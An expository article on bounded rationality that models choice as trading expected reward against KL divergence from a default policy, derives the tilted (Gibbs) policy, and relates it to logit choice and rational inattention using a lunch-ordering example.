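# Resource-bounded decision-making as a trade-off between a default policy and reward

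## What it means to mix a default with reward-seeking

Resource-bounded decision-making is choice by an agent that lacks the time, memory or computing power to work out which action is best. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In one family of mathematical models, such an agent has a default way of acting and incurs a penalty for departing from it, so it departs only where the gain in reward makes up for the penalty.

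A regular customer is ordering lunch from a menu of eighty dishes. She nearly always has the noodle soup, and if the waiter is already at the table she will order it again. Given five minutes, she might read a page of the menu and switch to a curry that looks clearly better. Given an idle afternoon, she could weigh up all eighty dishes. In the model, she starts from her habit and moves towards the dishes she would enjoy more, with a penalty that grows with the distance she moves. That distance is measured between her usual odds of ordering each dish and her new odds, so switching to a dish she already orders every other week is a shorter move than switching to one she has never considered.

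### Why perfect maximisation is out of reach

Economists traditionally modelled a decision-maker as maximising expected utility. In this model, the agent assigns every possible outcome a value and a probability, then takes the action with the highest average value. Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that this requires the agent to foresee every outcome, rank all of them consistently and know how likely each one is. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations when making complex choices. In chess, for example, he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations.

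Even Leonard Savage, a statistician and founder of the theory, had doubts about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

Complexity theory makes the complaint precise. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, fixes a small decision problem with a handful of actions and known utilities, and varies only the evidence. The decision-maker sees a signal, knows the process that generated it, and must pick the best action given both. Unless one action is best in every state of the world, no algorithm can always do this in reasonable (polynomial) time. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which implies that no fast method can always tell whether more than half of the possible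 inputs to a logical formula make it true. The problem is hard even with only two possible signals. Approximation is hard too. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic procedure can guarantee, after every signal, a larger share of the attainable payoff than the best single fixed action guarantees. A fixed action is the simplest kind of default, so an agent with limited computation may have no better guarantee than a default provides. These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works for every source of evidence, but most everyday choices may still be easy.

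Simon's alternative was to look for an option that is good enough, a strategy researchers call satisficing. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. A chess player looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position and stops on finding one. Simon used a procedure of this kind to cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred. The threshold, which he called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Researchers use Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" for the wider programme of replacing perfect rationality with something a limited agent could manage.

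Simon also considered an idea closer to the model of defaults and reward. He noted that if the cost of finding alternatives were in the same units as the payoff, one could rank options by a weighted sum of the two and define an optimal amount of persistence. He set this aside because an agent does not generally know its own search costs. The same objection applies to any model that subtracts a cost of deciding from the reward.

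### Other ways to model a limited agent

One answer moves the optimisation from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program performs at least as well, in its environment, as any other program that its machine could run. Some program must meet this standard, whereas a chess program built to find the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to human minds. On their account, people need not solve the optimisation problem themselves, because evolution and learning have already done most of the optimising and left them with rules of thumb that work well enough. The drawback of this approach is that the theorist has to specify the machine's elementary operations and how long each one takes.

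A second approach has the agent reason about its own reasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's utility minus a penalty for the time or energy used. The agent keeps thinking while some computation has positive value, and then acts. But working out these values also takes computation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) argues that this leads to an infinite regress. Subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility gives a new function to maximise, and maximising it perfectly takes further computation that the penalty doesn't cover. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Crude versions of the approach still work well in practice, for instance in limiting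 how far ahead a chess program looks.

The model of defaults and reward also subtracts a cost from utility, so the same charge of regress may seem to apply. Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent never solves the combined problem. It pursues its reward until it runs out of resources, at a moment it could not foresee, and then acts on whatever it has reached. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate balance of reward against cost. This reply answers the charge of regress and partly answers Simon's objection. But it makes the equation an observer's description, and leaves open whether the cost in it corresponds to anything the agent uses up.

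Psychologists who study heuristics reject the general optimality principle. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) reviews evidence that simple rules which ignore some of the information can be more accurate than rules which use all of it, particularly when samples are small and outcomes are hard to predict. This evidence conflicts with accounts in which an agent always gives up reward by using less information, but the conflict is limited because the trade-off holds for an agent whose rewards are given, while the heuristics results concern agents that must estimate what is good from little data and can easily read too much into it.

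### The quantities in the model

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The default policy, also called the prior, reference or base policy, is the one the agent follows before it deliberates, or before training on reward changes it. Reward, or utility, is the number the agent is modeled as trying to make large.

The usual measure of distance from the default is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its default probability, averaged over actions using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

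Suppose the customer's default is soup with probability 0.9 and curry with probability 0.1, and that after a look at the menu she is equally likely to order either. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Always choosing curry would give a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats, while always choosing soup would give only 0.105. The measure is not symmetric. Moving from a default of even odds to 0.9 and 0.1 would give a divergence of 0.368 nats. If the default gives an action zero probability, any policy that uses that action has infinite divergence, so no finite reward can bring the action into the policy.

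The agent then chooses the policy P that maximises

F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where x runs over the actions, U is the reward and Q the default. The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. Ortega and colleagues call the whole quantity the free energy, a name borrowed from physics. The number α is the rationality parameter, which sets the exchange rate between reward and information. At α = 0 information is so dear that the agent stays with its default, and as α grows without limit the agent becomes a pure maximiser. All the agent's limitations, whether of time, memory or attention, have to fit into this one number.

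If curry is worth 1 to the customer and soup 0, three of the policies open to her score as follows.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Free energy, α = 1 | Free energy, α = 2 | Free energy, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: curry 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Curry 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.511 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Curry every time | 1.00 | 2.303 | −1.30 | −0.15 | 0.54 |

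Of the three policies, the default scores highest at α = 1, ordering curry half the time scores highest at α = 2, and always ordering it scores highest at α = 5. Policies between these can score higher still. At α = 1, for example, ordering curry about 23% of the time scores 0.16. In this model, a hurried customer is therefore somewhat more likely to order curry than she would be by default.

Many studies replace distance from a fixed default with a related quantity, the mutual information between situations and actions. It measures how much the action depends on the situation. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, call it policy complexity and define it as

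I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/P(a)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. (They use logarithms to base 2, and so count in bits.) Take a year in which half the days are cold. A customer who has soup on every cold day and salad on every warm one has a policy complexity of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If she only leans that way, choosing the matching dish three times in four, the figure drops to 0.131, and if she has soup every day it is zero.

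Mutual information is also an average KL divergence, where the default is how often the agent takes each action overall. The two measures can therefore differ. Someone who gives up soup for good and eats curry every day is far from the old default, but their policy has zero complexity.

### One equation, several notations

In economics, the theory of rational inattention, which Lieder and Griffiths trace to Christopher Sims, uses the scarcity of attention to explain why people react slowly and somewhat randomly to financial news. Control theorists use the equation to steer a system while penalizing departures from an initial policy, as in Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). Psychologists use it to describe people who cannot track every detail of a situation. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman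 (2024) treat the link from situation to action as a communication channel of limited capacity. In machine learning, developers who train a language model on reward often subtract a penalty based on how far the model drifts from the starting model.

The notation is easy to misread because it varies between papers. Psychologists use β for the rationality parameter, so a large β means an agent that pursues reward closely. Papers on language-model training usually use β for the inverse of that parameter, the penalty per nat of divergence from the default, so a large β means a model that stays near its default. Ortega uses different conventions in the two papers cited here, and Q stands for the default in one literature and the reward in another.

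| Where | Default | Reward | Trade-off symbol | A large value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and colleagues | Q(x) | U(x) | α, divides the KL term | close to pure maximisation |
| Ortega and Braun | Pᵢ(x) | U*(x) | α, multiplies the KL term | close to the default |
| Lai and Gershman; Liu and Gershman | P(a) | Q(s,a) | β, multiplies the reward | close to pure maximisation |
| Language-model training (usual form) | π_ref | r | β, multiplies the KL term | close to the default |

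### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories of what people actually decide, theories of what they should decide, and the standard used to judge the result. The free-energy equation is used in all three roles, and evidence for it in one role may provide little support for it in another.

Liu's theorem establishes that exact maximisation is infeasible in general, but it gives no reason to think that limited agents fall short of it in the particular way the free energy describes. Testing this requires an experiment in which rival models predict different behaviour. Lai and Gershman designed such tasks, in which 200 online participants learned which of three keys to press for each picture. When two of three pictures share a best key, their model predicts that mistakes on the third will lean towards the shared key. A standard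 learning model with the same amount of noise predicts mistakes spread evenly over the wrong keys.

Training experiments on neural networks show what a given optimisation procedure produces. When developers include a KL penalty in the training objective, they build in the trade-off, so a network staying near its default is not a discovery about limited agents. It would be a finding if the network stayed close to its starting point without the penalty. Developers who use the penalty can still learn how much reward the network gains per nat of divergence from the default.

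Observing a finished system tests only whether the equation describes its behaviour, and this test is easy to pass. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. Here, the fit is perfect if the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of the ratio of its observed probability to its default probability, divided by α. A good fit is informative only if the analyst fixed the default and the reward beforehand, or if values inferred from one set of choices predict another.

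## One decision: deriving the trade-off and solving it

The free-energy equation penalizes an agent for departing from its default policy, in proportion to the KL divergence between its new policy and the default. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun have defended this penalty in a series of papers since 2010. They argue that an agent can act as if deliberation were penalized without calculating the penalty. They then set three requirements for the deliberation penalty and show that only one formula meets them.

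### Regress and interruption

An agent that subtracts a penalty for thinking from its utility faces a regress, because maximising the difference takes more thinking, which must be penalised too. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own deliberation resources. They don't object to agents thinking about how to think, only to defining bounded rationality that way.

Their alternative, a search for reward that ends without warning, can also be formalized. It uses a list of penalty functions C₁, C₂ and so on, in increasing order, with one for each point at which the search might end. As the agent works, it produces policies that are optimal for U − C₁, where U is the utility, then for U − C₂, and so on. It doesn't learn which penalty applies until its resources run out. A customer who reads the menu until the waiter arrives is in this position. She looks for the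 best dish and has a favourite at every moment. Someone who watched her over many lunches could describe her as trading enjoyment against reading time.

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe a person who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and remembers the highest number so far. If a single draw has probability F(v) of showing v or less, the highest number after m draws is v or less with probability F(v)^m. With ten equally likely balls numbered 1 to 10, the chance of having seen the 10 is 10% after one draw, 65% after ten and over 99% after fifty. The person follows a fixed rule, but the result looks to an observer like a random choice that improves with effort.

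This escapes the regress when something outside the agent ends the search. But the same paper describes a person who stops when further draws no longer seem worth the effort. For one urn, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, Ortega and Braun calculate that the best stopping point is about 35 draws. To find that number, the person would have to know what is in the urn and weigh the benefit of searching against the penalty, and the paper says a bounded agent must not be able to reason this way.

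Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the philosophical problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop. An interruption explains why the agent stops, but not why stopping is rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, argues that a solution should specify exactly which decision problem the agent faces, show that the problem typically has a rational answer, and show that bounded agents plausibly face it. Interrupted search does well on plausibility, since the agent thinks only about its reward. It does less well on rationality, because the policy it has when interrupted is optimal only for an objective that the observer supplied, and any policy is optimal for some objective of that kind.

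The economist Barton Lipman defends the approach that Ortega and Braun reject. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines a choice between a sure $100 and a bet that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime. A person can read this rule without knowing what it implies. Besides choosing immediately, they could run a calculation, look for an approximation or buy a book of algorithms, and they may be unsure how well any of these would work. Each source of uncertainty adds new options for resolving it. Lipman proves that the list of options stops growing if this process continues far enough, past every finite level. The agent can then take whichever option looks best. Only the modeller has to work through the infinite construction. On this view, it is consistent to assume that a limited agent uses the best decision procedure.

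Thorstad doubts that a problem with infinitely many levels has much to do with the problems limited agents face. Neither answer is complete. Lipman shows that optimising over decision procedures is coherent, but the resulting problem is remote from real deliberation. Ortega and Braun describe a realistic process but do not show that stopping was rational. That omission matters less if the free energy describes behaviour than if it is a standard for good decisions. Even if it only describes behaviour, interruption implies only that there is some penalty, not that the penalty is a KL divergence.

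### Three requirements on a cost

To find the form of the penalty, Ortega and colleagues treat deliberation as narrowing a set of possibilities B to a smaller set A inside it. In their illustration, the agent draws possibilities from B at random until one lands in A. If A has probability 1/8 within B, this takes eight draws on average. They require the penalty for narrowing B to A to have three properties.

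- **Dependence on probability alone.** The cost is a continuous function f of the probability of A given B.
- **Additivity.** Narrowing from a set C to B and then from B to A costs the same in total as going straight from C to A.
- **Monotonicity.** The likelier the target, the lower the cost.

When an agent narrows the possibilities in two steps, the probabilities multiply. If half of the possibilities survive the first step and a quarter of those survive the second, an eighth remain. The resources used in the two steps must add, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) for any two probabilities p and q. A logarithm satisfies this equation because it turns multiplication into addition.

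Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, prove that no other function will do, using an argument adapted from Claude Shannon's work on entropy. The idea is to measure every cost in halvings. Reaching a target of probability 1/8 takes three halvings, so it costs three times as much as a target of probability 1/2. For a target of probability 1/10, consider reaching it three times in a row, which has probability 1/1,000. This lies between 1/512 (nine halvings) and 1/1,024 (ten halvings). By monotonicity, three such steps cost between nine and ten halvings, so one step costs between 3 and 3.34. A hundred steps in a row narrow the range to between 3.32 and 3.33. Longer runs narrow it further, and it closes on log₂ 10, or about 3.322. The same argument works for any probability, so

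f(p) = −(1/α) ln p,

where α is a positive number that sets the units.

### From the cost to the free energy

The customer now chooses among three dishes. By default she orders soup with probability 0.7, salad with probability 0.2 and curry with probability 0.1. We can represent this default as 10,000 equally likely lines of thought, of which 7,000 end in soup, 2,000 in salad and 1,000 in curry. Thinking about lunch rules some of them out, leaving, say, 947 soup lines, 736 salad lines and all 1,000 curry lines. The new probability of each dish is its share of the 2,683 remaining lines, which is about 0.35 for soup, 0.27 for salad and 0.37 for curry.

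With α = 1, the cost of this deliberation is −ln(0.2683), or 1.32 nats. Ortega and colleagues show that a cost of this kind always splits into two parts. Write s for the share of all lines that survive, s(x) for the share that survive among those ending in action x, Q for the default and P for the new policy. The surviving lines that end in x make up a fraction Q(x)s(x) of the original total. They also make up a fraction P(x) of the survivors, so

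s P(x) = Q(x) s(x).

Taking logarithms, averaging over the actions with weights P(x) and multiplying by −1/α gives

−(1/α) ln s = Σ P(x) C(x) + (1/α) Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where C(x) = −(1/α) ln s(x) is the cost of the narrowing within action x. For the customer, this is 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for curry, and the average under her new policy is 0.98. The other 0.34 nats are the KL divergence of the new policy from the default.

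Ortega and colleagues then define the utility of an action as a constant minus C(x). With the constant set to 2, soup has utility 0, salad 1 and curry 2. Subtracting both sides of the equation from the constant gives the free energy, which is expected utility minus 1/α times the KL divergence. Here it is 2 − 1.32 = 0.68.

So far, the algebra only describes a deliberation that has already happened. To get a theory of choice, we have to fix the utilities in advance and find the policy that maximizes the free energy. In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) explicitly replaces the costs C(x) with arbitrary numbers and renames them utilities. The three requirements do not justify this replacement, because they concern the cost of narrowing down possibilities, and a customer's enjoyment of curry is a separate fact about her. Once the utilities stand for enjoyment, the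 requirements still support measuring distance from the default by KL divergence, but the exchange rate between nats and enjoyment is a further assumption.

The change also affects what counts as deliberation. Under the requirements, the customer's deliberation is 1.32 nats, but the deliberation term in the free energy is only 0.34. The other 0.98 appears in the equation as reward she misses by not always having curry.

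### Solving for the policy

The problem is to choose the probabilities P(x) that maximise the free energy, given that they must sum to 1. The standard method is to add a term λ(1 − Σ P(x)), where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and to set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero:

U(x) − (1/α)(ln[P(x)/Q(x)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) × exp(−1 − αλ). The last factor is the same for every action, so it only has to make the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is therefore

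P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x)).

This is the tilted policy, also called the Gibbs or Boltzmann policy. The agent multiplies each default probability by the exponential of α times the reward, then rescales. To confirm that this is a maximum, one can rewrite the free energy of any other policy R as

F(R) = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) KL(R‖P),

where KL(R‖P) is the divergence of R from the tilted policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So the tilted policy is the only maximum, and its free energy is (1/α) ln Z.

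Ortega and colleagues call this maximum the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent would value as much as facing the decision. At α = 1 the customer's Z is 0.7 + 0.2e + 0.1e² = 1.98, and its logarithm is 0.68, the same figure as before. The table shows how her choices change as α rises.

| α | Soup (reward 0) | Salad (reward 1) | Curry (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Value, (1/α) ln Z |
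|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.27 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

As α approaches 0, the exponentials all approach 1, so the policy returns to the default and the value becomes the default's expected reward. As α grows, the term for the best action dominates Z, and the value approaches the highest reward available. In this limit, the customer always orders curry. Her policy is still 2.30 nats from the default, but the penalty per nat is zero. If several actions tie for best, the limiting policy divides its probability among them in the same proportions as the default. (Ortega and colleagues say that it divides the probability equally, which is true only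 if the default gives those actions equal probability.) They also allow α to be negative, which makes the policy favour low rewards and can represent an adversary.

As α increases and the customer deliberates more, the probability of choosing salad rises at first and then falls, as it does for other middling options. The probability of an action changes with α at the rate P(x)(U(x) − Ū), where Ū is the current expected reward. An action therefore becomes more likely while its reward is above Ū and less likely once Ū exceeds it. Salad has a reward of 1, and Ū passes 1 just before α does.

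The first nats of departure from the default also raise the expected reward the most. The first 0.07 nats raise it by 0.27, while going from α = 2 to α = 3 takes 0.62 nats and adds only 0.26. At any α, a further small departure adds 1/α units of reward per nat. An agent with a given α stops where this gain equals the penalty per nat.

### A penalty or a budget

An agent might have a fixed number of nats to use instead of a penalty for each one. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, compare this to an author who makes an article as good as possible by a deadline. A third version fixes the reward and minimises the number of nats, as when a student does just enough work to pass.

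All three lead to the same set of policies. Suppose a policy R diverges from the default no more than the tilted policy P does. P has the higher free energy, so R cannot have a higher expected reward. P is therefore the best policy when the budget equals P's divergence. Conversely, the divergence of the tilted policy rises steadily with α, from zero up to the divergence of the policy that always takes the best action, so every budget in that range corresponds to one value of α. For the customer, a budget of 0.34 nats corresponds to α = 1. With 2.30 nats or more, she can order curry every time.

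The correspondence holds for one decision with fixed rewards, but the two agents behave differently if the rewards change. Suppose the customer comes to care twice as much about lunch, so that the dishes are worth 0, 2 and 4. If she trades reward against information at a fixed rate, with α = 1, she behaves as she would have done before at α = 2, using 1.21 nats and ordering curry 71% of the time. If she has a fixed budget of 0.34 nats, her choices do not change. An experimenter could therefore tell the two agents apart by increasing the rewards.

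### In what sense the policy lies between default and maximum

Taking logarithms of the solution gives

ln P(x) = ln Q(x) + αU(x) − ln Z.

For any two actions x and y, the log-odds under the tilted policy are the default log-odds plus α(U(x) − U(y)). Raising α therefore shifts the log-odds in proportion to the difference in reward. This makes the tilted policy a geometric interpolation between the default and a policy with a higher α. For example, the α = 1 policy is the product of the default probabilities to the power 2/3 and the α = 3 probabilities to the power 1/3, rescaled to sum to 1. The policy that always picks the best action can't be an endpoint, because it gives every other action zero probability, and a geometric average would keep those probabilities at zero. The agent only approaches that policy as α grows.

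The more familiar way to combine two policies is linear. The customer could follow her default on some days and order curry on the rest. To match the tilted policy's expected reward of 1.02 at α = 1, she would have to set aside about 39% of days for curry.

| Policy | Soup | Salad | Curry | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
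| Linear mixture, 39% curry days | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.40 |

The mixture needs about 20% more nats than the tilted policy to reach the same expected reward. If it were limited to 0.34 nats, its expected reward would be only 0.96. It is less efficient because it reduces the probabilities of soup and salad by the same proportion, even though salad is the better dish. The tilted policy moves some of the soup orders to salad, which changes the default policy less than moving them all to curry. With only two dishes, the mixture and the tilted policy would be the same, because the expected reward would determine the whole policy.

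The linear mixture is still a natural description of someone who usually acts on habit and occasionally thinks a decision through. Its KL divergence of 0.40 nats compares her overall frequencies with the default. If she uses the full 2.30 nats on each curry day and none on the others, her average is 0.89 nats. The KL divergence of a policy can therefore understate how much an agent deliberates when its effort varies from one occasion to the next.

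### How much the requirements assume

Monotonicity is the least controversial requirement. The requirement that cost depend only on probability is stronger than it looks, because it implies, for example, that narrowing a thousand dishes to five hundred has the same cost as narrowing two dishes to one. It also makes cost independent of the search method. Gottwald and Braun point out that an algorithm that checks a list item by item takes longer than one that repeatedly halves a sorted list. With a thousand items, the first needs about 500 checks on average and the second about ten. Both reduce uncertainty by the same amount, so the requirement assigns them the same cost.

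The result depends most on additivity. In the random search that Ortega and colleagues use as their illustration, the natural measure of resource use is the number of draws, which is not additive. Finding a target of probability 1/16 takes sixteen draws on average, but narrowing to a quarter of the possibilities and then to a quarter of those takes four draws each time, or eight in total. The logarithm of the number of draws is additive, but the resources used in the search grow with the number of draws itself.

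Gottwald and Braun ask what remains without additivity. Their basic step of deliberation moves a little probability from one action to another that the agent already favours more, relative to the default. They require only that every such step raise the cost. Many measures pass this test, including the whole family

Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where f can be any strictly convex function with f(1) = 0. (These are called f-divergences.) Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives a squared measure, for which the best policy has the form

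P(x) = Q(x)[1 + k(U(x) − Ū_Q)],

where Ū_Q is the default's expected reward and k grows as the penalty weakens. The formula holds as long as no probability falls below zero. Reward now enters in a straight line instead of through an exponential, and this changes the customer's choices. At the same expected reward of 1.02, she orders soup 31% of the time, salad 37% and curry 33%. Salad is now her most frequent choice, whereas the KL cost makes it her least frequent. Under the squared cost she also gives up soup altogether once k reaches 2.5, while under the KL cost she never quite does so at any finite α. The form of the cost therefore leads to different predictions about behaviour.

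The best argument for additivity comes from splitting a decision into stages. A diner, for example, might first choose between hot and cold food and then pick a dish. Gottwald and Braun prove that the KL divergence, up to a constant factor, is the only cost in their framework whose total is always the same whether or not the agent splits the decision. For every other f-divergence, the cost of deciding in one step is at least as high as the cost of deciding in stages, and sometimes higher. Under the squared measure, picking one of four equally likely dishes has a cost of 3 in a single step and 2 in two stages that each halve the options. An agent free to organise its decisions would decide in stages. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that the KL divergence may be the part of the cost that no strategy can remove. They have not proved this for costs in general, and the argument is weaker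 for an agent that cannot easily sort its options into groups.

Gottwald and Braun prove that as α rises, the tilted policy requires more deliberation under every measure that meets their basic condition, not only under KL divergence, though the size of the increase depends on the measure.

Gottwald and Braun also criticise how Ortega and Braun's early versions handle reward (Braun is an author on both sides of this disagreement). Those versions put the requirements on utility itself. In the 2010 paper, an event is more probable because it is more desirable, and the utility of having coffee and a croissant is the sum of the two parts, apart from a constant. The 2011 version applies similar rules to gains in utility. Read literally, this would make soup the customer's favourite dish, since she usually orders it. The papers deal with this by treating the default as the product of an earlier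 utility, to which a new reward is then added. Gottwald and Braun prefer to keep utility and probability separate from the start, with a strict relationship between them only in the agent's final policy. This avoids having to turn a cost into a reward, and it gives the same tilted policy when the cost is a KL divergence.

### One parameter for every limit

Ortega and colleagues say their central assumption is that α can represent every limit on the decision-maker. This keeps the model simple but hides the differences between limits. Suppose the customer has time to read only the first page of the menu, which lists soup and salad. She switches all her soup orders to salad and still has curry one time in ten out of habit. Her expected reward is 1.10, at a divergence of 1.35 nats. A tilted policy would give the same expected reward at a divergence of about 0.42 nats. No value of α reproduces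 her behaviour, because the model assumes she can shift a little probability towards every good dish, including those on pages she has not read.

Gottwald and Braun allow for cases like this by restricting which policies the agent can reach. They also let α vary between stages of a decision, so an agent might choose a restaurant carefully and a dish carelessly. Both extensions make the model more realistic, but the analyst then has to find out which policies are available or how much effort goes into each stage.

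Even where the single parameter α is enough, a researcher can't separate it from the size of the rewards by observing choices in one decision. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing α by ten leaves the tilted policy unchanged. For example, someone who cares little about lunch but thinks hard about it can order the same dishes as someone who cares a great deal but hardly thinks. Telling them apart requires an independent measure of reward or effort.

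A further problem arises when the menu changes. If α and the default odds are fixed, adding a dish never changes the relative odds of the dishes already there. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Ortega and Braun acknowledge in their 2012 paper that it has drawn strong criticism. If a menu has one soup and one curry, equally good and equally likely by default, the customer orders each half the time. If the restaurant adds a second soup practically identical to the first, and the default treats all three dishes equally, she will order soup two times in three. Standard models of random choice in economics and game theory often assume such an equal default. A default that divides the original soup's probability between the two soups avoids the problem, so the customer still orders curry half the time.

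Ortega and Braun reply that a new set of options may change the default and also α. This answers the objection, but the model makes no prediction for the new set until someone specifies how the default and α change.

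## Where the default comes from when attention is costly

The tilted policy depends on the default, but the single-decision model does not specify where the default comes from. Economists have either assumed that the default gives every action the same probability or worked out which default is best for the agent.

### Logit choice

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace random-choice models to experiments in which psychologists asked people to compare two lights or two sounds. People's answers followed the difference in intensity, but with some randomness when the difference was small. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its intensity. With payoffs in place of intensities, this rule fails when a payoff is negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes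 the odds. The logit rule avoids both problems by taking exponentials:

P(x) = exp(αU(x)) / Σ exp(αU(y)),

where the sum runs over all the actions y. This is the tilted policy with a uniform default, because equal default probabilities cancel.

Economists usually derive the logit rule by assuming that the agent misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, the choices follow the logit rule exactly. Nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why errors should have that distribution.

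McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to games, where each player's rewards depend on what the others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds noisily to expected payoffs that take the other players' noise into account. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing policy alone.

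Goeree and colleagues describe two people who each choose between two locations. The first is worth V minus the probability that the other person goes there, and the second is worth 0.5. If V is 5/3, the first location is better whatever the other person does, so both go there in the Nash equilibrium. Under the logit rule, each goes there 63% of the time at α = 1, 84% at α = 5 and 98% at α = 20.

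Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any such game without further restrictions on the errors. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The agent judges the better action correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 in 90% of cases and underrates it by 18 in the other 10%. The errors average zero, yet the agent takes the worse action 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers who apply the theory assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, an agent with two actions chooses the better one at least half the time.

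A freely chosen default raises the same difficulty. It affects choice in the same way as adding (1/α) ln Q(x) to the reward of each action, so the analyst can make an inferior action as likely as they want by choosing Q. A uniform default removes that freedom, but it implies that as α approaches 0, the customer becomes equally likely to order any of the eighty dishes. One would expect a hurried person to order her usual soup.

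### Choosing what to find out

In Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, an agent does not know which situation it is in. It has beliefs about how likely each situation is, and it can learn more before acting, at a cost. It also decides what to learn, as when a firm chooses which questions to ask a job candidate.

Suppose the head cook at the customer's restaurant works on 80% of days, and a stand-in works on the other 20%. The head cook makes good soup and poor curry, and the stand-in makes good curry and poor soup. A good dish is worth 1 to the customer and a poor one 0. She knows how often each cook works but not who is in the kitchen today. She could ask the waiter, try to judge from the smell, or order without finding out.

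Rational inattention measures what she learns by the fall in her uncertainty, or entropy, −Σ P(s) ln P(s) over the situations s. Before she investigates, her entropy is 0.500 nats. If the evidence leaves her 90% sure of one cook or the other, it falls to 0.325, so she has acquired 0.175 nats of information. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* motivates this measure with an agent who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, so the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

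An agent that acts optimally never pays to distinguish two signals that lead it to the same action, since merging them would save information without changing what it does. The information it acquires about the situation therefore equals the mutual information between situation and action, or policy complexity. So the agent maximises

Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) U(a,s) − (1/α) I(S;A).

Matějka and McKay prove that the best policy has the form

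π(a|s) = P(a) exp(αU(a,s)) / Σ P(b) exp(αU(b,s)), where P(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s)

and the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. (They write λ for 1/α.) This is the tilted policy again, but the default is now P(a), the frequency with which the agent takes each action overall. If nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, these frequencies are equal and the ordinary logit rule follows. The theorem therefore supplies a reason for logit choice that does not depend on extreme value errors, and shows when to expect something else.

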